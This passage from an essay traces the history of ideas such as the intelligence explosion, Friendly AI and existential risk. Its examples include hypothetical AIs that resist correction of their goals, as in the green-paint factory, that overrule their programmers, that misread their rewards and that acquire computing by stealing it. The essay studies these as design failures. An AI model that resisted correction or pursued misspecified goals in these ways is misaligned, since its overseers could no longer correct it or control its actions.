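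### Chalmers fills in the missing steps

Chalmers wanted anyone who rejected the conclusion to have to say which step they rejected. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence, at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises:

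1. Someone will eventually build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

Chalmers argued that AI would arrive within centuries and that the later steps would each take decades at most, unless a "defeater" such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop intervened. This is a much slower explosion than most people imagine. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

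He based the first premise mainly on the brain. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second premise requires a method that people can keep improving. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce cleverer babies. A more faithful copy of a brain is also no cleverer than the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because engineers can improve the learning process and run it for longer.

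The third premise is Good's. Suppose people design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design a machine better than any that people can design, and so better than itself. This reasoning is sound, but it covers only one generation. For the improvement to continue, each gain in intelligence must bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the "proportionality thesis" and thought it was the best place to attack the argument.

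He gave an example of how it might fail. A 10 per cent gain in one generation might be followed by a gain of only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even an endless series of such gains would compound to only about 21 per cent, so machines could keep designing better machines for ever without an explosion.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott, one of Chalmers's critics, objected that shrinking increases of this kind reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument had already ruled them out, because it defined each machine as more intelligent than the last by at least a fixed amount. The reply is logically correct, but somebody still has to show that machines will keep producing successors that meet the definition.

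Another common objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity, so it cannot explode. Chalmers thought the argument did not depend on intelligence being a single quantity. It requires only an ability that helps to create more of itself, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. Programming might be the first ability, since a good programmer of AI systems can create a better programmer, and scientific reasoning might be the second. Wisdom or happiness might not improve along with programming, so an explosion in one ability could leave others roughly where they were.

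Chalmers's article drew 26 commentaries, which was about as close as the idea had come to a poll of academic opinion. By his count, four were wholeheartedly in favour of the singularity and about eleven others were sympathetic, while three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical. Only three of the firm sceptics engaged with the argument in detail. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentaries concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

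### What "explosion" means in numbers

A simple equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback. Let I be the capability of the best AI and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = c · I^k

The constant c sets the initial pace, and k measures how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. If k is 0, capability has no effect on its own growth. The table starts with I = 1 and c = 0.1 a year, so capability initially grows at 10 per cent a year in every row.

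| Feedback | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1/2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| k = 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| k = 2 | 2.0 | 10 | no value: infinite at year 10 |

An observer would have trouble telling the rows apart for the first few years. With k = 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. With k = 1/2, capability grows by a larger amount each year, but the percentage rate falls. Only k = 2 gives a singularity in the mathematical sense. The first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

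Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, which Chalmers quotes, used the same pattern. In it, computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once computers do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole series ends within four years. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because a machine may think faster without thinking better.

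The equation shows that "explosion" can refer to quite different curves, and that self-improvement alone does not determine which one the world is on. It is not a forecast, because nobody knows k, k may change as capability rises, and real machines would reach physical limits long before their capability became infinite.

### Yudkowsky's nuclear pile

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn this uncertainty into a research question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking an AI can do after using its thinking to get better hardware or algorithms for itself. He noted that several people had modelled sudden economic growth but almost nobody had modelled Good's explosion. In Robin Hanson's model of an economy run by copies of human minds, for instance, output doubles within months although none of the copies is smarter than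 a human. Yudkowsky did not count that as an intelligence explosion.

He illustrated his question with the first artificial chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in a rackets court at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. Such a reaction keeps growing if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if it leads to fewer. Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite reached an average of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes.

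The pace was gentle because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. Without those delayed neutrons, the number would have been below one. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought it to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this from the physics, but someone who simply added bricks and watched the instruments would have had very little warning.

Yudkowsky used the nuclear pile to define three cases, though he said he did not mean that minds behave like uranium. In an "intelligence fizzle", each round of investment returns less than the last. Millions of artificial von Neumanns would get only slightly more done than one, because the easy discoveries have already been made and each further gain takes exponentially more computing. In an "intelligence combustion", AI joins a world economy that has long grown roughly exponentially and gradually speeds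 it up, perhaps until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. In an "intelligence explosion", a machine improves itself on a short timescale by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing access to more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky favoured the third case. He argued that evolution had not needed exponentially more effort to get from one early human species to the next. He also thought human progress was a poor guide, because people had reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers but had never been able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI, he argued, could do the equivalent. He admitted that nobody understood thinking well enough for a calculation like Fermi's, and hoped only to answer the rougher question of which case was more likely.

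Under these labels, "explosion" had come to mean something much faster than it did in 1962. An economy that doubles every few months counts only as "combustion", though it would easily be an explosion by Good's original definition, "far faster than has ever occurred before".

### Do good ideas run out too fast?

*The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, a widely read 2017 essay by François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that no brain improves itself alone, because most of what people can do comes from the civilisation around them. That civilisation already improves itself, since science produces tools that help to produce more science. Yet by his reckoning scientific progress had been roughly steady while the number of scientists rose sharply, because bottlenecks and diminishing returns offset the extra effort. Yudkowsky replied that this underrated the brain, because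 a chimpanzee gets little from human civilisation however it grows up. His point from 2013 also applies, since the researchers in Chollet's history could not redesign themselves. Chollet was also writing when AI did almost none of the work of AI research, whereas by 2026 it was doing a growing share.

The philosopher David Thorstad developed the point about diminishing returns in more detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He is willing to grant that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes how fast their intelligence would grow afterwards. Even if it doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, so advocates often assume faster growth. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite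 at 18. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary and thinks they need correspondingly strong evidence.

Forecasters have wrongly extrapolated fast growth before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a k = 2 curve to world population and found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve fitted past data quite well, but birth rates later fell, and a little over eight billion people were alive when that day passed.

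Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad also cites economists who found that the research behind each doubling of computer chip capacity became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Capacity still doubled every two years or so because the industry spent far more.

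The chip figures weaken Good's argument less than they first appear to. At one doubling every two years, capacity rose about three-million-fold over the period, while the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, so every 1 per cent gain in capacity made the next gain about 0.2 per cent harder. Suppose the same held for AI. If every 1 per cent gain in capability increased the amount of research that machines could do by more than 0.2 per cent, the extra research would more than offset the extra difficulty, and k in the equation above would be greater than 1. If the increase were less than 0.2 per cent, k would be below 1 and the percentage growth rate would fall.

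That calculation assumes that better chips translate into more research, which Thorstad doubts. Fifty years of doubling every two years multiplies capacity by about 33 million, and he asks in what sense computers have become 33 million times more intelligent. Research also needs experiments and equipment, which do not speed up because the researcher thinks faster. So the evidence that ideas get harder to find sets a pace that self-improving machines would have to beat, but it does not by itself rule out an explosion. That pace may be very different for AI software than for drugs or chips.

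Thorstad's objection also bears less on Chalmers than on Bostrom. Chalmers needs only a limited number of fixed-size steps, perhaps a hundred, and allows decades for them. On the burden of proof, he had argued in his reply to the commentators that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. A reader can accept this and still agree with Thorstad that the singularity hypothesis deserves little credence.

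### Drier words for the same process

By 2025 "intelligence explosion" was appearing in work on how governments and companies should prepare for one. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves. In a software intelligence explosion, AI writes better AI software for existing chips. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips, and in a full-stack explosion, it also builds the factories and produces the chips. The loops run at different speeds because new software can be ready in weeks, while a new factory takes years. The type of explosion also affects who gains power, since a software explosion could happen inside one company, while a full-stack explosion would need mines, factories and the cooperation of many countries.

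Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is mostly about the consequences. It argues that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, forcing people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Its examples include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, and digital beings that might deserve moral consideration. A century of progress in four years would be a finite, 25-fold acceleration. Yudkowsky had insisted in 2013 that an intelligence explosion was different from a general speed-up of technology. In Forethought's work, the speed-up is the main reason to care about the explosion, which brings the phrase close to what Good meant by "explosive" in 1962.

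AI companies have mostly preferred "recursive self-improvement", a term that also came from Yudkowsky's circle. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) introduced Yudkowsky as the foremost researcher on "Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement". The "Foom" in its title is a comic-strip noise, used for a sudden takeoff. "Recursive self-improvement" describes the mechanism without implying how fast it runs or where it stops, so it also covers Chalmers's shrinking series of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent. The researcher Paul Christiano has called an intelligence explosion very likely while predicting a slow takeoff. These views are compatible, although the word "explosion" usually suggests something sudden.

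The drier term is easier to put into a company's rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 listed "AI self-improvement" among the dangerous capabilities the company tracked, alongside biological weapons and hacking. One sign of the critical level was an AI that could produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it had taken in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. An outsider with access to the company's records could check that, unlike Altman's announcements about the singularity.

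"Self-improvement" is also an imperfect term, because an AI system that writes the code that trains its successor stays the same, while the company gets a different, better system. Good noticed in 1962 that a machine with interests of its own might care whether it was improved or succeeded by a better machine.

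## "Friendly AI": a fear restated as a design problem

In his 1965 argument, Good left open how to make an ultraintelligent machine docile. Yudkowsky turned that question into a field of study, and in 2000 he began calling it "Friendly AI".

### From a mailing-list question to a book

In September 2000, subscribers to the Extropians' mailing list argued under the heading "Why would AI want to be friendly?" One, writing as Zero Powers, imagined being the AI and resenting humans for bothering it with their "puny, little problems". Yudkowsky replied that an evolved human would feel that way, but that this was no evidence of how a machine would feel. In another message, he wrote that if an AI had the goal of being friendly, the goal would be there "because the programming team put it there".

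Later that month a subscriber asked what "friendly" meant. Yudkowsky answered with a sentence from a work in progress, which already capitalised the word. A Friendly AI would avoid destroying or modifying any sentient being without permission, and would try to fulfil legitimate requests after checking for unintended consequences. An AI that did this would be "at least a partial success from an engineering perspective".

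Not everyone on the list saw an engineering problem. Eugene Leitl thought an AI could gain nothing from dealing with humans except the atoms in their bodies. Samantha Atkins replied that, if so, everybody should work to make sure nobody ever built one. The writer Damien Broderick did not consider Friendly AI premature himself, but he expected mainstream AI researchers to see it that way, like fitting a horse and buggy with a windshield for breaking the sound barrier. Yudkowsky responded by imagining a horse and buggy that could improve itself.

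Yudkowsky had only recently come to see a problem himself. In November he admitted he had been "somewhat cavalier" about it because he had assumed by default that morality was objective. If any sufficiently intelligent mind will discover and obey moral facts, nobody needs to design a machine to be good. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described his earlier plan as building a powerful self-improving process and waving it "cheerily on its way". Once he stopped assuming objective morality, he had to explain where the machine's good behaviour would come from.

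Yudkowsky's explanation of Friendly AI began as a "small subpaper" of "Coding a Transhuman AI", but by April 2001, when he announced it in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), it was more than twice as long as the rest of the parent document. The contents list of this draft, version 0.9, included "the secret actual definition of Friendliness". The finished book, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), came out on 15 June. In a note at the top of the section defining Friendliness, he told readers who had jumped straight to it to "forget it" and read the rest first.

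### Three senses and an opposite

Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that can make real-world plans to achieve goals. The actions have to stay beneficial however capable the AI becomes, so a method fails if it works only while the AI is stupid or believes something false.

In Yudkowsky's glossary, "Friendly AI" can mean the field of study, an AI designed to be Friendly, or an AI that is Friendly now. The last two senses differ because a carefully designed AI may still go wrong. He illustrated the last sense by writing that the first AI to reach superintelligence in a rapid takeoff "had better be a Friendly AI".

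In the same entry Yudkowsky called the name "an umbrella term for multiple design methodologies", which is close to how Rip and Voß use "umbrella term". But he added that within the book "a Friendly AI" meant one with the architecture described there. The name therefore referred both to the whole field and to his own design. By 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was using it for Yudkowsky's approach to machine morality. Anyone with a competing design might reasonably have hesitated to work under that name.

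The opposite term, "unFriendly", was broader still. The glossary calls an AI unFriendly if it has suffered a catastrophic failure or if its builders did not follow Friendly AI design principles. Taken literally, this makes a harmless AI unFriendly if its builders used some other method. Yudkowsky's later entry, *Friendly AI*, defines an unFriendly AI more carefully, as one that specifically does not aim at humane objectives. It adds that some things, such as a rock, are neither Friendly nor unFriendly.

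### Rebels, rules and wishes

Stories about dangerous machines had mostly been about robots that rebel, robots whose built-in laws fail, and servants that take orders too literally. Yudkowsky grouped all of these under the term "failure of Friendliness", which he defined as a mistake that causes an otherwise Friendly AI to do something unFriendly, whether the mistake is in its goals or in its beliefs about the world.

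He was most dismissive of the fear that an AI would rebel. He argued that humans resent exploitation and low status because their ancestors lived in groups where tribal politics strongly affected who ate and who found a mate, a history AIs don't share. He asked readers to imagine punching a young AI on the nose. A human would hit back without thinking, but the AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. To come up with retaliation on its own, it would have to work out that the attacker meant to do damage, that the two of them were opponents, as in chess, and that hitting back would discourage later attacks.

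None of this makes an AI safe. In one of his examples, an AI controls a city's traffic, and its only goals are to prevent congestion and get people places on time. It might start running over pedestrians to speed up the cars. It would be an ordinary traffic controller "to whom it has never occurred" that running over pedestrians is bad, not a fanatic who thought traffic mattered more than people.

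Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human, appeal to people who imagine a machine that needs restraining. Yudkowsky called this the "adversarial attitude". *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory, compares it to charging at a door that seems locked but is ajar. Engineers who build a mind from nothing also decide what it wants, so it has no inherent hostility for the laws to restrain. If the engineers get its wants wrong, adding more laws means relying on their ability to outwit it.

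The idea of a wish that goes wrong comes from tales of genies and pacts with the Devil. Yudkowsky pictured the possible interpretations of a wish as a region, with those that fulfil its spirit near the centre and those that fulfil only its letter at the edges. A resentful genie deliberately chooses an interpretation at the edge. A golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, chooses one because it does not understand the wish, and digs a ditch ten miles long. Yudkowsky thought people worried far too much about wishes going wrong in this way. People who decide to cross a street don't fear that they will take the decision as an instruction to pave it over, so a mind can evidently have wishes without misreading them.

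Grouping these stories together gave designers something to look for in every case, an error in a goal or a belief, but it left out part of what the stories were about. The scholar Kevin LaGrandeur, cited in Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, found that in old tales of artificial servants the disaster comes from a clash between their great powers and their status as slaves. Yudkowsky's answer, to design a mind with nothing to resent, deals with the danger but not with whether it is right to make such a servant.

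### Content, acquisition and structure

Yudkowsky divided the design problem into content, acquisition and structure. Content is what the AI decides, such as whether a doctor may help a dying patient who asks for a lethal injection. Acquisition is the AI's ability to learn what is Friendly. Structure is whatever makes the AI want to learn this.

Most arguments about robot ethics are about content, which Yudkowsky called "the icing on the cake". He thought programmers were almost certain to make mistakes in content, so he cared more about whether the AI would let them correct those mistakes. He thought acquisition was probably harder than structure in absolute terms. But an AI has to be very good at learning before it can be dangerous, so its builders would already have solved most of acquisition by then, whereas nobody would solve structure by accident.

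*What is Friendly AI?* illustrates the structural problem using the example of an AI in a car factory whose fixed, ultimate goal is to paint cars green. When the factory decides to switch to red, the AI predicts that it will paint fewer cars green if it lets the programmers change its goal, so it resists the change. It doesn't need malice or an instinct for self-preservation to do this. An AI would likewise resist changes to any other goal it treats as correct by definition.

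Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the AI hold its goals as hypotheses. The factory's AI would think that painting cars green was probably right, and would treat whatever the programmers typed as evidence. He called this "external reference semantics" because the goal refers to something outside the AI's current description of it, and that description may be wrong.

He worked through the arithmetic with 100,000 possible worlds. The AI starts out 90 per cent confident that action X is Friendly, and with expectations about how often the programmers will comment and how often they will be mistaken.

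| | Programmer approves | Programmer objects | Programmer is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds where X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Worlds where X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Resulting chance that X is Friendly | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

One objection is enough to turn the AI from fairly confident to almost certain that X is wrong. Silence makes it a little more confident in X, because programmers are more likely to speak up about something bad.

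The same figures also show that uncertainty alone does not ensure that the AI will accept correction. Suppose the programmers approve X on two occasions, then discover a problem and object. If the AI treats the three remarks as independent evidence, each approval multiplies the odds in favour of X by 80 and the objection divides them by 9,000. The odds start at 9 to 1 and finish at 6.4 to 1. The AI is still about 86 per cent confident in X and may overrule the people trying to correct it.

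Yudkowsky knew that probabilities were not enough, and warned that calling a number a probability "doesn't make it one". He wanted the AI to understand where its goals had come from. If it believes in X only because its programmers approved of X, and it knows that people discover their own mistakes, then a later correction cancels the earlier approvals instead of being weighed against them. He called this "causal validity semantics". It requires the AI to have a good model of how its programmers think and make mistakes, which is demanding for an AI early in its development.

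A comic dialogue in the book shows what happens when some of these pieces are missing. A programmer tells an AI, "Love thy mommy and daddy", and it decides to turn the universe into copies of him. In the first version, it rejects his correction because accepting would mean fewer copies. After one repair, it decides that its real goal is his satisfaction and offers to rewire his brain. After another, it accepts the correction but has already transformed the American Midwest. The final version first asks what he meant, because a ten-second delay does much less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake.

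### A warm word for an alien mind

Yudkowsky named the subject after a human disposition, friendliness, although he called anthropomorphic thinking "the curse of futurists" and spent much of the book trying to correct it. He referred to AIs by the invented pronouns "ve" and "vis" because "he" or "she" would have implied human mental traits.

Near the beginning, he defended the name by explaining that it refers to "external behaviors that a human would roughly call 'friendly.'" It does not imply any particular mechanism inside the machine, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. By this definition, an AI could be Friendly without feeling anything. The Alignment Forum's entry on the term likewise says that a Friendly AI need not be personable, compassionate or fun to spend time with.

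This defence works for the definition but not for the design. An AI's behaviour today is weak evidence of what it will do once it is far more capable, so Yudkowsky had to consider what was going on inside it. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. He asked programmers to aim for "unity of will" with the machine and to seriously try to become Friendly themselves. In the book's questions and answers, he compared the AI he wanted to Martin Luther King. Given these descriptions, it is understandable that some readers pictured a kind person.

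"Wanting" can have a technical meaning here. Yudkowsky introduced goals with the example of a thermostat, which steers a room towards a certain temperature without feeling anything. People will say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 73 degrees, but they don't call it friendly.

"UnFriendly AI" seems to me a worse term than "Friendly AI", because an unfriendly person is usually hostile. It suggests the resentful robot that Yudkowsky considered absurd, whereas his traffic controller kills people without any ill will. Listeners also can't hear the capital letters that mark the technical meaning.

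In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky issued a "misleading terminology alert" about the "AI" in "Friendly AI". He wrote that "Artificial Intelligence" was inaccurate and that he should really be talking about a "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process".

### A task for designers

The book's policy chapter considers three courses of action. Yudkowsky marked regulation and relinquishment (an agreement not to develop the technology) with minus signs, and "selective support" with a plus sign.

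He expected regulators to adopt whatever sounded safest, which would probably mean unbreakable Asimov-style laws. He also doubted that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and allow a court to verify compliance. He compared such a law to one requiring well-organised code, under which programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked organised.

The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed relinquishment in *Wired* magazine in 2000, writing that "we" must give up certain technologies. Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. He argued that computers would keep getting cheaper, putting AI within reach of governments that had refused to sign any agreement, then smaller groups, and finally a lone hacker in a basement. He challenged anyone who disagreed to start by persuading the whole world to give up nuclear weapons.

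He also thought people were bad at comparing dangers on this scale, which he called existential risks, borrowing Bostrom's term. Suppose one plan has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger but otherwise carries a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, for a total risk of 85.5 per cent. Someone who finds every such risk equally unacceptable may still prefer it to a plan that always carries a 20 per cent risk.

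Selective support meant choosing which technology you wanted to see first and helping to develop it. Yudkowsky chose Friendly AI because it could help people handle nanotechnology safely, while safe nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe. He also argued against waiting, because more computing power would make AI easier to build but no easier to make Friendly. The strategy did not need a political majority, since each supporter would help a little. It also favoured the Singularity Institute, which had its own Friendly AI project and was asking for donations.

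Yudkowsky argued against regulation on the assumption that the brightest researchers would lead the most advanced projects and would understand the problem best. But this would not help in a situation he also described, where computing was so abundant that people could evolve an AI by brute force. Friendliness would take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would win. Humanity might then survive ten leading projects, he wrote, "but not a hundred". Laws exist partly to deal with such races, but Yudkowsky offered only the hope that every competent project would subscribe to Friendliness.

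The name "Friendly AI" favoured his answer because it described a design problem, and people tend to leave those to designers, whereas anyone may have an opinion about a danger to humanity. Yudkowsky did raise questions about power in the book, but he mostly left them for the finished AI to work out. In one scenario, a superintelligence called a "Sysop" acts as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system and makes it impossible to harm people without their permission. Whether humanity should live under a Sysop looks like a constitutional question. Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers had no right to decide it, but he left the decision to the AI rather than to voters. The AI would derive the answer from basic moral principles and the facts.

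He treated misuse similarly. He looked forward to the day when an advertising company's AI would refuse to target cigarette advertisements, or an AI working on nanotechnology would refuse to develop weapons. He offered far fewer suggestions for what to do about an owner who preferred an AI that would not refuse.

### Who took up the name

The first endorsements came from people Yudkowsky already knew or whose work he admired. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called the book "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Drexler wrote that the institute had begun to fill a great gap in the picture of humanity's future. Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net, had published *What is Friendly AI?* on 3 May 2001, six weeks before the book was finished.

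That article argued that the problem belonged to "today, not tomorrow". It compared the problem to the Y2K bug, the two-digit dates that companies had spent a fortune correcting before 2000. A programmer who had thought of it in advance could easily have used four digits. Similarly, goals held as hypotheses would be easy to include in a new AI but perhaps very hard to add to an old one. The institute admitted that its forecast of true AI within ten years was not conservative.

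Goertzel's praise did not mean he agreed with the theory. In October 2000, Yudkowsky had reported that Goertzel imagined an AI growing more intelligent slowly, inside an ordinary human economy. Yudkowsky hoped either to convince him that this would happen faster or to persuade him to "overdesign" in case it did. In the book, he explained the reasoning for overdesign with the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many people as expected will pay to cross, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

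Nine years later the name was in the standard university textbook on AI, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Its passage on Friendly AI, which Wikipedia quotes, cites a chapter Yudkowsky published in 2008, not the 2001 book. The passage keeps his main idea, that designers should expect their designs to be flawed, but it explains friendliness as "a desire not to harm humans". That is an inner state, and it covers only half of his definition, because a Friendly AI was also supposed to benefit people.

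The legal scholar John McGinnis took up the name in 2010 but wanted a larger role for government than Yudkowsky had. He suggested that the state fund Friendly AI research, with panels of scientists choosing the projects, as the National Institutes of Health does for medicine. According to Wikipedia, Yudkowsky's institute generally aimed to keep governments out of the research. LessWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* notes that researchers replaced the name with "AI alignment" from around 2015.

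### What would humanity want?

An AI that is willing to learn what is Friendly still needs a definition to learn. In 2001 Yudkowsky's working assumption was that the AI should respect people's wishes, fulfilling requests and not causing involuntary pain, death or alteration. For his "actual definition", he imagined superimposing the basic psychology of all human beings. Selfish desires would largely cancel out, because each favours a different person, while the altruism that people share would add up like the light waves in a laser.

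*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* replaced this account with a more developed one. In Yudkowsky's example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but wouldn't get him what he wants. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

The proposal applies this to everybody and to much harder questions. The AI should work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had "grown up farther together". If Fred wants to murder Steve but would be horrified by it once his hatred had faded, the murder is not part of his volition. The AI should act only where people's imagined wishes agree.

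Yudkowsky saw that such a scheme could justify almost anything by appealing to people's better selves. He proposed measuring how far each prediction was from a person's present views, how uncertain it was, and how much it contradicted itself. The AI should need strong agreement before steering humanity towards something specific, and much less before preventing something. If wishes extrapolated far from our present ones placed a huge and incomprehensible value on cheesecake, that wouldn't justify filling people's lives with it, but it might justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

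He did not intend this as a permanent government. The AI's first task would be to determine what humanity wanted in its place, which might be a different AI or none. The programmers would still have to choose the AI's initial definition of volition, and he acknowledged that their choice could affect the outcome. He was not very attached to the details. He revised part of the essay two days after writing it, left the correction in the text, and warned that in 2005 he might scrap the whole idea.

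By then he also thought the task was harder. In 2001 he had expected a project to spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it Friendly. In 2004 he said that building an AI that wipes out humanity was the easier problem, and that more computing power would keep making it easier. He considered it only moderately difficult to decide what a Friendly AI should do, and thought the hard part was specifying any goal at all that would not end up killing everyone.

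### Smiling faces

He illustrated that hard part with, among other examples, an AI trained to make humans smile, which might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed something similar in 2001. He wanted intelligent machines to have an innate love for people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and engineers would build what they had learned into cleverer machines as their basic source of reward. Hibbard also thought the institute's guidelines on Friendly AI neglected politics, because he believed safe AI would require public regulation.

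The 2004 essay does not name Hibbard, but in 2008 Yudkowsky explicitly used the smiley faces against Hibbard's proposal. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise human happiness better than any person could, and would never mistake a microscopic picture for a happy human being. Yudkowsky answered that the machine might know the difference and still pursue the pictures, if its training examples had never separated the two.

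I think Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange if a machine's goal is fixed after training, because a machine can understand what its makers meant without being motivated by it. His argument is weaker if people can keep correcting the goal, as his own 2001 design was meant to allow. His policy chapter had already explained why he opposed regulation, and Hibbard's point about politics did not depend on whether machines could learn from smiles.

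Other critics doubted that anyone could build a Friendly AI. Goertzel came to believe that people could not do it with the knowledge they had. According to Wikipedia, he suggested building a mildly superhuman "AI Nanny" to watch over humanity and delay more dangerous machines until someone solved the problem. Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, editors of the journal *The New Atlantis*, argued that no one could ever guarantee friendly behaviour. They wrote that theories of Friendliness would require great powers of prediction as well as "certainty and consensus" about how to value different outcomes.

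Yudkowsky had tried to do without that consensus by having the AI act only where people's considered wishes agreed. If those wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt was supposed to "fail visibly and safely", with the AI calling a programmer or shutting itself down. But other teams would still be trying to build AI, and they would not have to include the same safeguard.

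## "Existential risk": one category for many ways to lose the future

In April 2001, two months before Yudkowsky finished his book on Friendly AI, Bostrom gave a talk about "existential risks" at a gathering of the Foresight Institute's senior associates in Palo Alto, California. The institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* includes his announcement of a "beefed-up" written version, which he hoped might become a white paper for the institute. Instead, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, formerly the *Journal of Transhumanism*, published it in March 2002.

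Bostrom thanked Leslie, Hanson and Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, among others, for comments. He referred readers to a draft of Yudkowsky's book for more on badly programmed superintelligence. Unlike Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI", which was something for people to build, "existential risk" meant a kind of loss from any cause, so Bostrom had to explain how great a loss must be to count.

### The cell marked X

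Bostrom began with misfortunes that everybody understands. He described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability. Scope could be personal, local or global. People can recover from an "endurable" harm or find ways to live with it. A "terminal" harm either kills them or cripples them for good, so that they lose most of their chance of living as they would like. Leaving probability aside, this gives six kinds of risk:

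| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Your car is stolen | Death |

He put no example in the last cell and called the risks that belong there existential risks. By his definition, such a risk threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

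Bostrom's use of "terminal" had already prepared readers for the part about potential. His personal examples included severe brain damage and a life sentence in prison as well as death, and his local ones included permanent enslavement. Just as a prisoner serving life has lost most of what a life can contain, humanity might survive for a very long time and still lose nearly everything it could have become.

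Probability here means the best estimate people can make at the time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still called the test the first man-made existential risk because people could not be sure beforehand.

### Which disasters count

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan does not meet Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. It could destroy the cities under attack, which makes it a local, terminal risk, but he did not think it would permanently thwart humanity's potential. An all-out war between the United States and Russia is harder to classify because nobody knows how badly it would affect the climate or whether civilisation would recover. He included it because that uncertainty is enough to make it an existential risk.

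A worldwide tyranny like Nazi Germany also falls outside the category if it lasts only ten years, although Bostrom called the prospect "extremely horrible". It would count as an existential risk if its surveillance or mind control were good enough to prevent any revolt forever. Two equally cruel regimes can therefore be classified differently, and in the ninth year their subjects could not be sure which kind they lived under.

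An asteroid that kills everyone is the easy case. Bostrom thought it would probably have to be between 3 and 10 kilometres across.

A permanent halt to technological progress also counts as an existential catastrophe. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* asks whether such a catastrophe has to be a specific event, or look catastrophic at all. A permanent halt need not meet either condition, since nobody would have to die early or even notice that anything had gone wrong. Bostrom included "technological arrest" because he thought humanity's potential included becoming posthuman, an assumption that critics later disputed. He concluded that without technology our chances of avoiding existential disaster would be nil, because never developing it would itself be such a disaster.

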